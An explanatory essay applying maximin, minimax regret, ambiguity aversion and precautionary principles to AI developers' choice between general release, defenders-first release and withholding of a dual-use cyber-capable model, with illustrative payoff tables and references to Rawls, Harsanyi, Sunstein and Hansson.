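# Maximin, Precaution and Ambiguity Aversion in AI Release Decisions

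## The release decision and what is uncertain in it

After training a capable AI model, a developer has to decide who may use it. Many of the skills that help people protect computer systems, such as finding flaws in software, are just as useful to people attacking them. Nobody can measure precisely before release how much the model will help either group, and some mistakes in the release decision can't be undone.

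The usual way to make a choice like this is to take the option with the highest expected value, which is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. Three families of rules depart from this by giving the feared harm extra weight. Under maximin, the decision-maker compares options only by their worst outcomes. The precautionary principle, best known from environmental policy, ranges from the mild claim that scientific doubt is no reason to delay protective measures to the strong claim that a credible threat requires them until someone shows the activity to be safe. Ambiguity aversion is a preference for known probabilities over unknown ones. Whether any of these suits an AI release depends a good deal on what the developer does not know.

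### Offensive and defensive uplift

Offensive uplift is how much a model raises attackers' ability to cause harm, and defensive uplift is how much it raises defenders' ability to prevent or limit harm. Both are relative to what each group could do without the model, so a model that writes excellent phishing emails gives almost no uplift to a gang that already writes excellent ones.

Researchers can estimate uplift with a controlled trial in which one group attempts a task with the model and another attempts it without. Turning the result into a decision is harder. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) notes that one framework sets its danger thresholds at "material uplift" without specifying how much uplift is material. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) gives a more exact measure, "efficacy uplift", which is the probability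 that an attack succeeds with AI divided by the probability that it succeeds without AI.

That ratio leaves out how many attacks there are and how much damage each one does. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, estimate the harm itself. For each type of attack they multiply the number of attempts per year (N) by the chance that an attempt succeeds (P) and the average harm of a success (h), once with the model and once without, and subtract:

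added harm = (N × P × h, with AI) − (N × P × h, without AI)

Suppose, with invented figures, that criminals make 1,000 attempts a year, succeed in 10% of them and do 50,000 dollars of damage each time, for a baseline harm of 5 million dollars. If a model raises the attempts to 1,200 and the success rate to 15%, the harm becomes 9 million dollars, of which 4 million is added harm. Efficacy uplift is 1.5, but total harm rises by 80% because the model also increases the number of attempts. Anterola and colleagues then scale the AI-related harm by a factor for the form of release. The factor is 1 for access through a public service, less than 1 for restricted access, and possibly more than 1 for downloadable weights, since users can copy the model and remove its safeguards. Offensive uplift therefore depends on the release option as well as on the model. They describe all their own input values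 as illustrative.

Their formula has no separate term for what defenders gain. An earlier framework covers both attackers and defenders. In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) asked whether publishing AI research prevents more misuse than it enables, and most of their answer also applies to releasing models. In their framework, what attackers gain depends on whether they would get the knowledge anyway and whether they can use it. The attackers who gain most are skilled enough to apply a discovery but could not have made it themselves. What defenders gain depends largely on whether a fix exists and how quickly it spreads. A software company can often patch a flaw within weeks and push the patch out automatically, but extra knowledge may help defenders very little against a virus with no vaccine.

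This is why the same model can favour defenders in one field and attackers in another, as Corsi, Kilian and Mallah (2024) also note in *Considerations Influencing Offense-Defense Dynamics From Artificial Intelligence*. They suspect that attackers often have the edge, because exploiting one weakness takes less coordination than defending everything. In cybersecurity, it is still uncertain whether AI helps attackers or defenders more, and the balance depends partly on choices about access, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). The benefit to defenders can be large. Mosk (2026), in *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?*, found that firms with early access to one model more than doubled the vulnerabilities they disclosed, relative to Chinese and Russian firms without it.

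### Three options

Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Oracle's Gambit* that the most important option for a model useful to both attackers and defenders is to give defenders a head start. The developer's choice is often described as releasing or not releasing, which omits this option because public release equips both sides at once and an embargo equips neither.

General release means making the model available to the public, either through a service the developer runs or as an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download, run and modify. Defenders-first release means giving vetted defenders access for a period before general release. Withholding means giving no outside party access. These categories are coarse, and the two forms of general release may carry quite different dangers, because a developer can switch off a service but cannot recall downloaded weights.

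### Risk, ambiguity and Knightian uncertainty

A developer may know the odds of each outcome well, roughly or not at all. Decision theorists call the first case risk, where probabilities are known or agreed, as in roulette. They call the second ambiguity, where the evidence supports a range of probabilities rather than a single one. The third is Knightian uncertainty, named after the economist Frank Knight, where people can identify the outcomes but cannot give them any probabilities.

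The legal scholar Sunstein (2024), in *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*, places risk, bounded ambiguity and "pure" Knightian uncertainty on a continuum. If the chance of a disaster lies between 1.99% and 2%, the situation is in practice one of risk. If it lies between 1% and 99%, the range is nearly useless and the situation is close to pure Knightian uncertainty. Bounded ambiguity falls in between, for example when the chance is above 1% and below 5% and there are no grounds for favouring any figure inside that range. Sunstein thinks pure uncertainty is rare in regulation, though perhaps not for a new technology at an early stage.

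Most release decisions probably fall between known probabilities and complete ignorance. A developer has evidence from test results, the history of earlier models, and the pace at which rivals are catching up. It can use this evidence to rule out some probabilities, but usually not to settle on one. There may also be harms that nobody has thought of, so the developer can't be sure of listing every possible outcome.

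### Netting the two uplifts

A small example with illustrative numbers allows the rules to be compared on equal terms. A developer has a model that is good at finding and exploiting software flaws, and the world may be in one of three states. In the favourable state, attackers gain little from the model and defenders gain much. In the harmful state, attackers gain faster than defenders. In the overtaken state, another developer's comparable model, without safeguards, spreads within months whatever the first developer does.

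Each payoff is the net effect on society, in arbitrary units. The last column uses probabilities of 0.7 for favourable, 0.1 for harmful and 0.2 for overtaken.

| Option | Favourable | Harmful | Overtaken | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General release | 60 | −100 | −10 | 30 |
| Defenders first | 30 | −30 | 20 | 22 |
| Withholding | 0 | 0 | −80 | −16 |

Defenders-first release is worth half as much as general release in the favourable state because most users have to wait. In the harmful state, the defenders' head start prevents much of the damage, but not all. Withholding has a value of −80 because, once the rival's model arrives, attackers have a powerful tool and defenders have had no chance to prepare.

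The expected value of general release is 0.7 × 60 + 0.1 × (−100) + 0.2 × (−10) = 42 − 10 − 2 = 30. Defenders-first release comes to 21 − 3 + 4 = 22 and withholding to −16, so general release has the highest expected value. The possible loss of 100 has a probability of one in ten, so it counts for only 10 points, and 10 points of expected benefit cancel it. This method is expected-value netting, the baseline from which the harm-weighted rules depart.

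Formal models of release work in much the same way but include more terms. Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, adds up the benefits of a release policy over time, subtracts the expected harm, discounts later years and then deducts a one-time amount for irreversible losses. Companies also weigh benefits against harms, though more in words than in figures. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) includes the aim that the benefits of the company's models should exceed their costs to the world. It requires the company's periodic risk reports to include a "risk-benefit determination", an explanation of whether and why the benefits justify the risks, but prescribes no formula for reaching one.

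It is debatable whether the overtaken state belongs in the sum. Shevlane and Dafoe want researchers to disregard the argument that someone else will soon publish the same thing, and to ask instead what decision they would want the whole field to make. Removing the overtaken state and rescaling the other two probabilities to 0.875 and 0.125 gives 40 for general release, 22.5 for defenders-first release and 0 for withholding. The order stays the same, but withholding no longer does any damage. Anthropic, by contrast, has moved towards taking other developers into account. In its earlier policy it promised to keep the absolute risk from its models acceptable whatever its competitors did, but in the current one it treats overall risk as the result of several developers' actions. If the company relies heavily on the argument that other AI systems already pose similar dangers, its board and its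 oversight trust must both approve the report. The extra check is sensible because every developer in a race can make that argument about the others.

### How wrong can the probabilities be?

The figure of 0.1 for the harmful state is the shakiest input, so it helps to know how far it could move before the answer changed. Keep the overtaken state at 0.2 and call the probability of the harmful state h, which leaves 0.8 − h for the favourable state. The expected values are then:

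- general release: 60(0.8 − h) − 100h − 2 = 46 − 160h
- defenders first: 30(0.8 − h) − 30h + 4 = 28 − 60h
- withholding: −16, whatever h is

The first two lines meet where 18 = 100h, at h = 0.18. General release is best when h is below 0.18, defenders-first release is best from there to about 0.73, and withholding is best above that.

This is break-even analysis, and the developer only needs to know whether the probability is above or below 0.18. Sunstein gives the example of a regulation that costs $100 million and has uncertain benefits of between $150 million and $5 billion. The regulation is justified because even the lowest estimate exceeds the cost. Likewise, if every credible estimate of h lay between 0.02 and 0.15, the developer could choose general release. But if the estimates ran from 0.05 to 0.30, the method would give no answer, because 0.18 falls inside that range. Under pure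 Knightian uncertainty, there is no range to compare with the break-even point.

The break-even point also depends on the other inputs. If h and o are the probabilities of the harmful and overtaken states, general release beats defenders-first release only when 100h + 60o is less than 30. If there is no chance of being overtaken, general release wins whenever h is below 0.30. If the chance of being overtaken is 50%, general release does not win at any h.

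### Why count harm more heavily?

People most often want a different rule because release is irreversible. Once people have copied a model's weights, the developer can't recall them, even if it later discovers dangers. But expected value can account for permanence, so this is a weaker argument for a special rule than it first appears. An analyst can make the payoff worse, as Commey does with the one-time deduction, and can also give credit to options that leave room to learn, since a developer that starts with vetted defenders can still widen access later. Waiting has drawbacks too, which appear in the example's overtaken column. Sunstein quotes guidance for US regulators, in force until 2023, that allowed them to defer a decision for lack of data but warned of the drawbacks of delay.

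A more serious difficulty is that the probabilities may be guesses. Raising h from 0.1 to 0.2 reverses the choice between general and defenders-first release, and a pre-release test probably couldn't tell those two figures apart. Some economists reply that people's choices always imply probabilities, so a decision-maker may as well state them. Sunstein answers, using an example from the philosopher Jon Elster, that a political scientist could produce a probability that Norway will be a democracy in the year 3000, but nobody would act on it.

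Treating all the states as equally likely does not help either. It gives defenders-first release an expected payoff of about 7 and general release about −17. If the analyst splits the favourable state into two with the same payoffs and again treats every state as equally likely, general release rises to 2.5, though nothing in the world has changed. Elaborate models have a similar weakness. Commey ran a release model on thousands of combinations of inputs and found that controlled access was the best policy in 7.7% of them when the inputs varied within narrow limits, and in 32.3% when the limits were wide.

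Uncertainty about the numbers, though, is not by itself a reason to lean towards caution. The 60 in the table and the −80 for withholding are as much guesses as the −100. Someone who wants to count harm more heavily needs a further reason to fear one kind of error more than the other.

That reason may lie in who suffers. Expected value sums everyone's gains and losses, so a gain for software companies can offset a loss to hospital patients who never used the model and whom nobody consulted. The developer bears only part of the harm. Commey represents a private laboratory's interest as its profit minus some share of the harm, and if that share is small, the laboratory may release a model that a planner counting all the harm would hold back. This shows only that developers should count harm to outsiders in full. Giving it more than full weight also requires the moral claim that imposing a loss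 on people who did not agree to it is worse than failing to bring them a benefit of the same size. Many people believe this, and it is probably the best ground for a harm-weighted rule. But it fits the overtaken state badly, because a hospital that the developer left without the model did not agree to face the rival's version undefended either.

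## Maximin: choosing by the worst outcome

Maximin is the simplest of the harm-weighted rules and also the most extreme. The decision-maker lists the possible outcomes of each option, finds the worst one, and takes the option whose worst outcome is least bad. If u(a, s) is the payoff of option a in state s, the rule is:

choose the option a with the largest value of min u(a, s)

where the minimum runs over all the states on the list. The formula contains no probabilities.

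The rule comes from statistics. A statistician often has to draw a conclusion from a sample without knowing which distribution produced the data, or how likely each candidate is. Wald (1945), in *Statistical decision functions which minimize the maximum risk*, proposed choosing the procedure with the smallest maximum risk. "Risk" here means a procedure's average loss under a given distribution, not a kind of uncertainty. In the simplest case, an example in *Statistical Decision Functions* (Wald, 1949), the loss is 0 for a right conclusion and 1 for a wrong one. The average loss is then the chance of error, and the statistician picks the procedure whose highest chance of error is lowest. Minimising the maximum loss amounts to maximising the minimum payoff, so the rule is called both minimax and maximin.

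Wald built this theory on the mathematics of two-person games in which one player's gain is the other's loss. In effect, the statistician plays against an opponent who always picks the most damaging state. (MacTutor, an online history of mathematics, mentions a disagreement over how much Wald drew on John von Neumann's 1928 paper.) This model only partly fits an AI release. Attackers do look for the weakest target, so it is reasonable to assume the worst about what they will try. But the states in the release table differ in whether the model turns out to be more useful for attack than for defence and whether a rival catches up, and no opponent decides either of these.

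The economist John Harsanyi wrote in *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality* (1975) that maximin and related rules were the prevailing approach to choice under uncertainty for about ten years. From the mid-1950s, theorists noticed how often these rules led to unacceptable decisions, and most switched to expected utility, which is expected value with each outcome measured by how much it matters to the person choosing. But maximin remained in use, and Sniedovich writes in *Wald's Mighty Maximin* that it has played a vital role in many disciplines since the 1940s.

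### The list of states decides the answer

Applying maximin to the release example requires only the worst payoff in each row. The table shows this payoff twice, first with only the favourable and harmful states and then with the overtaken state added.

| Option | Worst outcome, two states | Worst outcome, three states |
|---|---|---|
| General release | −100 | −100 |
| Defenders first | −30 | −30 |
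| Withholding | 0 | −80 |

With two states, maximin favours withholding, because nothing happens if nobody gets the model. With three states, it favours defenders-first release, because a developer that withholds may leave defenders unprepared for the rival's model. General release ranks last in both cases. Removing the overtaken state therefore changes the decision under maximin, although it left the order of the options unchanged under expected value.

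Withholding scores −80 under maximin whether the probability of the overtaken state is one in five or one in a million. The choice between withholding and defenders-first release depends only on comparing the damage that remains when defenders have a head start (30) with the damage when a rival's model arrives and they are unprepared (80). If the second figure were 25, maximin would again select withholding.

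This gives a lot of power to whoever writes the list of states. Suppose a developer who wants general release adds a fourth state, in which a major attack comes so soon that only defences already in wide use would help. In that state, general release scores −90, defenders-first release −120 and withholding −150. The worst outcomes are now −100, −120 and −150, so maximin recommends general release. Maximin doesn't require the developer to give the new state a probability. Expected value would, and other people could then argue that the probability was too high.

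### When Rawls thought the rule reasonable

The best-known defence of maximin is a limited one. Rawls (1999), in *A Theory of Justice*, imagines people choosing the basic principles of their society without knowing what position they will have in it. Rawls argues that they should choose as maximin directs, but also writes that the rule is "not, in general, a suitable guide for choices under uncertainty". It becomes plausible when the situation has three features, which Rawls takes from the economist William Fellner:

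- **No reliable probabilities.** Knowledge of the likelihoods is impossible, or at best extremely insecure.
- **Little interest in further gains.** The person choosing cares very little, if at all, for anything above the minimum that maximin guarantees.
- **Unacceptable alternatives.** The other options have possible outcomes that the person could hardly accept.

They work best together, and Rawls thinks the choice of a society has all of them to a high degree. Someone who secures basic liberties and a decent income has little reason to gamble them for more wealth, especially if losing could mean serfdom. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Original Position* entry adds that nobody can renegotiate the choice, and that Rawls later gave the lack of probabilities only a minor role. That change makes some sense because, as *Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* (2023) points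 out, people can give bad outcomes extra attention even when they know the probabilities exactly.

The philosopher Stephen Gardiner turned these conditions into a policy rule in *A core precautionary principle* (2006), which holds that society should take precautions against the worst case when all three are met. In an example of Gardiner's that Sunstein quotes, option A brings either $100 or being shot, and option B brings either $50 or a slap on the wrist. If nobody can say how likely the outcomes are, B looks sensible, because the extra $50 matters so little compared with the chance of being shot. Gardiner also requires the threat to be realistic, so that an invented catastrophe can't trigger the rule.

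Gardiner thought that climate change and genetically modified crops met the conditions. Sunstein replies that the crops example now looks badly out of date, which is a reason for care with any new technology. *There is no core to precaution*, a 2009 reply to Gardiner, questions whether any single rule describes what careful people do, and offers a few practices from navigation as a better guide.

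### Does an AI release meet the conditions?

A release decision comes fairly close to meeting Rawls's condition on probabilities. The developer in the example might have estimates of the harmful state's probability ranging from 0.05 to 0.30. Rawls's choosers have less to go on, since they know nothing about their chances, but "extremely insecure" is a fair description of estimates that vary this widely. Rawls adds that scepticism about probabilities is especially reasonable when the decision-maker has to justify a fundamental decision to others. A hospital that loses its systems to an attack is unlikely to accept the developer's private estimate of 10% as a justification.

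Whether the alternatives are unacceptable depends on the model. Society can absorb a year of slightly more successful phishing, but it may not be able to absorb long failures of hospitals and water systems. A model that could help someone start a pandemic would meet the condition more clearly than most cyber models. The guaranteed minimum also has to be tolerable. If the overtaken state is realistic, withholding guarantees nothing better than −80, so a developer can't defend it as the safe choice. Defenders-first release guarantees −30, which may or may not be tolerable.

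The hardest condition to meet is that the chooser cares little about gains above the minimum. In Rawls's society, those gains are mostly extra wealth and advantage for people who already have enough. In an AI release, many of the gains are prevented attacks. The 60 points that general release earns in the favourable state may partly represent hospitals that stay open because someone found a flaw in their software in time. A developer that considers harm to one hospital intolerable can't consistently treat preventing harm to another as a luxury. Disclosed vulnerabilities doubled at firms with early access to one model, which suggests that the gains can be substantial.

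A developer could meet this condition if the benefits were mostly convenience, such as faster routine programming, and the dangers were grave. A developer could also come close if the delay were short, because defenders-first release loses only part of the benefit, and only temporarily. In the table, however, defenders-first release still halves the favourable payoff, which is a large loss for a developer to be indifferent to.

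Climate ethicists have had the same argument. Gardiner held that the costs of stabilising emissions were manageable, whereas Sunstein thinks following maximin on climate would mean far higher energy prices and probably more unemployment and poverty. Steigleder, Graf Keyserlingk and Richter (2024), in *The Argument from Catastrophe in Climate Change*, object to comparing climate policy with Rawls's thought experiment, which has one decision-maker, or a group in exactly the same position, and two well-defined alternatives. Climate policy has many decision-makers, nobody knows in enough detail how to build a carbon-free energy system in time, and the remedies may carry catastrophic risks of their own. A country with strict rules may also just push polluting industries abroad.

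A developer that withholds a model may send its customers to a rival with weaker safeguards, and "defenders first" could mean early access for fifty companies for two weeks or for five thousand for a year. Release decisions also differ in how permanent they are. The Stanford Encyclopedia entry accepts that maximin is irrational in most situations, particularly where people will have a chance to recoup their losses. A developer can release a withheld model next month, but it can't take back published weights. Rawls's reasoning is therefore strongest against open weights and weakest against a closely monitored public service, although some harms from a service are permanent too.

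### Hansson's four limits

Even where the conditions hold, someone still has to fill in the table. In *The Limits of Precaution* (1997), the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson treats maximin as a formal version of the precautionary principle and finds four limits to using it that way, all of which matter for a release.

Precaution requires a developer to consider the worst outcome of withholding a model as well as the worst outcome of releasing it. The two-state table includes a state in which release goes badly but none in which withholding does. The maximin verdict for defenders-first release therefore has a better claim to be precautionary than the other maximin verdict.

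Maximin also requires the outcomes to be comparable, or nobody can determine which is worst. The release table hides this problem by putting everything on one scale. A real developer might have to compare a wave of attacks on small businesses with a future in which a few vetted companies hold powerful hacking tools that nobody else has. People who agree on every fact could still disagree about which of these is worse, and they can't apply maximin until they settle it.

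Maximin also needs a standard for which outcomes count as possible. Someone has to exclude far-fetched scenarios, and Hansson finds it difficult to draw the line in a principled way. According to the philosopher Jeroen Hopster, writers on precaution agree that some line is necessary. But drawing it brings back some of the probabilities that the rule was supposed to do without. As Sunstein notes about Gardiner's requirement of realism, anyone who can dismiss an outcome as unrealistic already knows something about its probability. The placement of the line matters because any state that is included can determine the decision, however improbable it is, while an excluded state has no effect. Suppose the developer lists a state in which any outside access leads to a loss of 10,000. Maximin then recommends withholding the model, whatever else is in the table, unless someone also lists a state in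 which only a released model could have prevented a loss of that size.

The last limit is that maximin's recommendation depends on how the decision is framed. Hansson warns that local cautiousness may add up to global incautiousness. For example, five careful developers might each consider only their own model and withhold it, and a careless sixth might then release its model when no defender has had a comparable tool. Each of the five followed maximin on its own decision table, yet the outcome is the one they would all have ranked last. A table drawn up for the whole industry would have shown this, but no single developer can make the industry's decision.

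### Harsanyi's flight to Chicago

Harsanyi rejects the rule altogether. In his best-known example, a person in New York must choose between a tedious, badly paid job in the city and an interesting, well-paid one in Chicago. The Chicago job starts the next day, so the person would have to fly there. The flight could crash, and death is worse than a dull job, so maximin requires taking the New York job, however small the chance of a crash and however good the Chicago job. By the same reasoning, maximin would rule out crossing a street, driving over a bridge or getting married.

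Harsanyi attributes the problem to a lack of continuity. A danger should influence a decision less as it becomes less likely, but under maximin its influence stays the same until the danger is excluded from consideration. Maximin can also ignore large differences in possible gains. In an example from Rawls, one option pays either 0 or n, and the other pays either 1/n or 1. Maximin always selects the second option because 1/n is more than 0. When n is 1,000, that means giving up a chance of 1,000 for a payoff of either 0.001 or 1. Likewise, raising the favourable payoff of general release in the release table from 60 to 6,000 would not change maximin's choice.

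This argument is decisive against using maximin everywhere, and Rawls agrees that the rule is irrational for large n. It is less effective against the restricted version, because Harsanyi's example breaks two of Rawls's conditions. Airlines have good statistics on crashes, and the traveller cares a great deal about the better job. The Stanford Encyclopedia entry makes the point by changing the lottery so that a person needs exactly 1/n to stay alive. Taking the guaranteed 1/n then makes sense, however large the prize.

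Harsanyi's more general argument, though, is that maximin gives reasonable advice only where it leads to nearly the same expected utility as maximising expected utility would. The release example fits this fairly well. With three states and the probabilities used earlier, maximin chooses defenders-first release, which has an expected value of 22 against 30 for general release, so it gives up a modest amount of expected value to avoid the worst outcome. With two states, it leads to withholding, with an expected value of 0 against 40.

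But the argument depends on probabilities, and the case for maximin rests on the claim that nobody has good ones. Harsanyi's remedy is to treat unknown possibilities as equally likely. In the release example, that made the answer depend on how finely the analyst divided the states, so neither side's rule avoids arbitrary choices about how to list the states.

### Sunstein's four objections

Sunstein takes a middle position and works through four objections to using maximin under Knightian uncertainty.

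One objection is that Rawls's conditions make the rule trivial, since a society that can remove a possible catastrophe while giving up almost nothing should obviously do so. Sunstein largely accepts this objection. Real policies seldom require giving up so little, and removing the worst cases associated with AI would also remove extraordinary gains in money, health and safety. Sunstein thinks the case for following maximin is far from obvious when it means giving up a great deal. In a release decision, Rawls's argument therefore supports maximin only when the defensive gains from release are small, and the rule then adds little to common sense.

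Economists have also objected that only an infinitely risk-averse person would use maximin. In one example, the first option offers a 99.9999% chance of a wonderful life and a 0.0001% chance of a terrible one. The second offers a 60% chance of a very bad life and a 40% chance of one just short of terrible. Maximin selects the second, which seems absurd. Sunstein answers that the example assumes the probabilities are known. Under pure Knightian uncertainty, nobody knows that the terrible outcome has a one-in-a-million chance, so avoiding it doesn't show an extreme attitude to risk. He concedes that the objection can succeed when people know a range of probabilities. If the chance of disaster lies between 0.02% and 0.05%, a person who gives up everything else to avoid it looks excessively cautious. Most release decisions involve such ranges, so his concession is probably more relevant to them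 than his answer.

Milton Friedman and others argue that because people's choices imply probabilities, Knightian uncertainty doesn't exist. Sunstein replies that an observer could also work out probabilities from the choices his two Labradors make about cars and strangers, but this wouldn't show that the dogs had good evidence. He also imagines an urn of 250 balls in unknown proportions, where drawing a blue ball wins $1,000 and drawing a green one loses $1,000. A person's decision to play gives no information about what is in the urn. Similarly, a company that releases a model acts as if the chance of harm were low enough, but the release is not evidence that the chance is that low.

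The objection Sunstein takes most seriously is that pure Knightian uncertainty is rare. Regulators can usually find frequencies, or at least a range, and can sometimes assign probabilities to the probabilities. He answers only that exotic cases do occur and that the world faces some of them now. Maximin would therefore apply to few AI releases. It might apply to the first model with a new and dangerous ability, but hardly to the fifth model of a similar kind, when there is a record of how people misused the previous four.

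### What maximin gains and what it costs

Sunstein concludes that anyone drawn to maximin should ask how bad the worst case is compared with the other bad outcomes, and what they would lose by avoiding it. Answering these questions doesn't require probabilities, but it does require knowing how much worse one outcome is than another, not just which is worse. Suppose a new technology could bring $2 billion a year in net benefits or a net loss of $10 million. A regulator following maximin would ban it. If the country can easily absorb a $10 million loss, the ban is a mistake, even though nobody knows the odds.

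These questions support one maximin verdict in the release table more than the other. With three states, moving from general to defenders-first release improves the worst outcome by 70 points, from −100 to −30, and lowers the best by 30, from 60 to 30. That looks like a good exchange for a developer that distrusts its probabilities. With two states, moving from defenders-first release to withholding improves the worst outcome by 30 points and lowers the best by 30, so there is no clear case for the extra caution.

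Cost matters even more when there are many dangers. Sunstein describes a society that faces many possible catastrophes with unknown odds, and other hazards that are less severe but still very bad, and may have a 90% chance of happening. If it spends heavily to remove the catastrophes one at a time, it may have nothing left for the likely hazards. A developer's safety staff and a government's testing budget are also limited.

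People seem to prefer a less extreme rule when researchers ask them how to distribute goods and services. In experiments by Norman Frohlich and Joe Oppenheimer, which Sunstein cites, most participants chose the highest average that left nobody below a fixed floor, rather than maximising the average alone or the position of the worst off. A developer could similarly rule out every option whose worst outcome falls below a limit, then choose the remaining option with the highest expected value. In the three-state table, a limit of −50 leaves only defenders-first release. A limit of −90 also admits withholding, but its expected value is lower. The rule selects general release only if the limit is −100 or lower. This rule is less sensitive to small differences than maximin, but someone has to justify the limit, and the second step again depends on probabilities.

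Sunstein thinks maximin makes most sense when one option's worst case is much worse than the other's, the potential gains are similar, and following the rule sacrifices little. He doesn't claim to have proved that maximin is irrational or that it is required. When a real catastrophe has unknown odds and waiting to learn more would be imprudent, he supports strong protective measures and accepts that society may end up with too many of them.

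### Minimax regret

Much of the trouble with maximin arises because it doesn't count missed benefits. Minimax regret is a related rule that does. For each state, the decision-maker identifies the best option and calculates how far every other option falls short of it. That shortfall is the option's regret in that state, and the rule is to choose the option whose largest regret is smallest. *Deep Uncertainty and Incommensurability* (2025) groups minimax regret with maximin among the conservative rules that can express precaution.

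In the release example, the best payoffs are 60 in the favourable state, 0 in the harmful state and 20 in the overtaken state. Subtracting each option's payoff from these gives the regrets:

| Option | Favourable | Harmful | Overtaken | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General release | 0 | 100 | 30 | 100 |
| Defenders first | 30 | 30 | 0 | 30 |
| Withholding | 60 | 0 | 100 | 100 |

Defenders-first release wins easily. It also wins without the overtaken state, when the largest regrets are 100, 30 and 60. Adding the contrived fourth state that tipped maximin towards general release doesn't change the result, because defenders-first release is only 30 points below the best option in that state. In this example, minimax regret is therefore much less sensitive than maximin to disagreement about which states to list. However, a state in which early general release was better by more than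 100 points would change the result.

The rule gets this result by treating a missed benefit of 60 the same as an added harm of 60. It guards against large mistakes in either direction, but anyone who thinks harming people is worse than failing to help them will find it too even-handed. They could count harms double before calculating the regrets, but they would have to justify the doubling separately.

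Its own flaw is that the ranking of two options can depend on which other options are available. Suppose someone proposes a fourth option, publishing the weights with every safeguard removed, with payoffs of 140 in the favourable state, −800 in the harmful state and −40 in the overtaken state. Its expected value is only 10 and its largest regret is 800, so none of the rules would select it. But it raises the best payoff in the favourable state from 60 to 140, which raises the largest regret of defenders-first release from 30 to 110. General release still has a largest regret of 100, from the harmful state, so the developer switches to general release because of an option it would never have chosen. Maximin doesn't have this problem, since adding an option leaves the worst outcomes of the others unchanged.

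Removing an option can also change the ranking. Suppose the developer considers only the favourable and harmful states. While general release is legal, the largest regret is 30 for defenders-first release and 60 for withholding, so the rule ranks defenders-first release higher. If a law then forbids general release, both have a largest regret of 30 and the rule ranks them equally.

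## Weak and strong precautionary principles

Maximin and minimax regret need a full table of payoffs. Governments often have to decide about a new chemical or technology before anyone can fill one in. Many treaties and legal systems require them to apply the precautionary principle, which grew out of the German *Vorsorgeprinzip* and concerns threats that scientists have not confirmed. The principle has so many versions that two people who endorse it may recommend opposite decisions about the same AI model.

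### Rio and Wingspread

The best-known weak version is Principle 15 of the United Nations' *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development* (1992). It covers threats of "serious or irreversible damage" to the environment, and holds that governments may not put off cost-effective protection just because the science is not yet fully certain.

Under the weak principle, a government can't justify doing nothing by arguing that scientists aren't yet certain. It can still argue that the damage would be minor or that the measure costs too much, and it remains free to choose among measures. Likewise, a developer with suggestive but inconclusive evidence that its model helps attackers couldn't cite the gaps in that evidence as a reason to skip cheap safeguards, but it could still release the model.

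The standard strong version dates from January 1998, when 32 scientists, lawyers, philosophers, activists and treaty negotiators met at Wingspread, in Wisconsin. SEHN, the network that convened the meeting, included their statement in *Wingspread Conference on the Precautionary Principle* (1998). The participants agreed that people should take precautions against any activity that threatens human health or the environment, even if scientists have not fully established how it causes the harm. They also agreed that the burden of proof should fall on "the proponent of an activity" and not on the public.

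The philosopher Sprenger (2012) explains in *Environmental Risk Analysis* why the Wingspread text is stronger than the Rio text. The Rio text is about whether uncertainty justifies inaction, while the Wingspread text creates a duty to act. The Wingspread text also drops Rio's requirements that the harm be serious or irreversible and that the measures be cost-effective. The Wingspread participants thought that risk assessment and cost-benefit analysis gave new products the benefit of the doubt and left victims to prove that a product had hurt them. They wanted the people behind an activity to "vouch for its harmlessness".

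The Wingspread Statement calls for precautionary measures but doesn't specify which ones. A developer that restricted its model to vetted users would be taking such a measure. The statement also requires an open process that includes the people affected and considers every alternative. Critics often read it more strictly, as a ban on anything that nobody has proved safe. On this stricter reading, which comes from combining the duty to act with the burden of proof, the restrictions stay until the developer shows that the model is safe.

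### Harm, evidence and remedy

"Weak" and "strong" are rough labels because a rule can be demanding in one respect and lenient in another. *Climate Uncertainty, Real Possibilities and the Precautionary Principle* (Hopster, 2021) gives a more exact analysis, drawing on work by the philosopher Daniel Steel and others. Every version of the principle has a damage condition that describes the harm to avoid, an evidence condition that sets how plausible the harm must be, and a remedy that the decision-maker should apply if both conditions are met.

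Each part of the precautionary principle can vary independently. The table applies four versions of the principle to the model from the release example, where credible estimates of h, the probability of the harmful state, run from 0.05 to 0.30.

| Version | Harm | Evidence | Remedy | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting rule | Serious harm to the public | Realistic possibility | Add safeguards | General release with safeguards |
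| Narrower harm | Severe suffering for millions | Realistic possibility | Add safeguards | General release as planned |
| Stricter evidence | Serious harm to the public | More likely than not | Add safeguards | General release as planned |
| Harsher remedy | Serious harm to the public | Realistic possibility | No outside access until the developer shows safety | Withholding |

The second version uses a definition of catastrophe that Hopster quotes from another philosopher, "outcomes in which millions of people could suffer severely". A wave of attacks on small businesses would not meet this definition, but a pandemic that someone started with a model's help would. The third version never applies, because no credible estimate of h reaches one half. The fourth version has the same harm and evidence conditions as the first, but it withholds the model from everyone, including the defenders who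 could have used it.

A remedy can also require action or forbid it. Hopster notes that the principle usually requires people to hold back from a risky new technology but to act against a threat already on its way, such as climate change, and that the difference is largely one of framing. An AI release fits both descriptions. Releasing a powerful model is a new and risky activity, but if a rival's comparable model will arrive within months, the threat is already on its way, and releasing the model to help defenders prepare may be the precautionary measure.

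Hopster includes two further constraints from Steel. Measures should be proportionate to the threat, and uncertainty should not lead to paralysis. The second constraint would count against a developer that kept commissioning tests while a possibly dangerous model stayed on the market.

### What makes a possibility realistic

One writer on precaution uses the term "anti-paranoia requirement" for the minimum standard of evidence that excludes far-fetched threats. Others call it a *de minimis* requirement, after the legal maxim that courts should not concern themselves with trifles.

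Many supporters of precaution also think that worse harms need less evidence to justify action. Hopster calls this inverse linkage. It seems to invite the paranoia that the minimum standard should prevent, because a terrible enough disaster would need almost no evidence. Hopster therefore applies the two ideas in a fixed order. A threat must first pass the minimum standard, whatever its severity. If it passes, greater severity lowers the amount of further evidence needed. The fear that 5G phone networks cause mass illness fails at the first step because it has no credible scientific basis, so the severity of the imagined harm is not considered.

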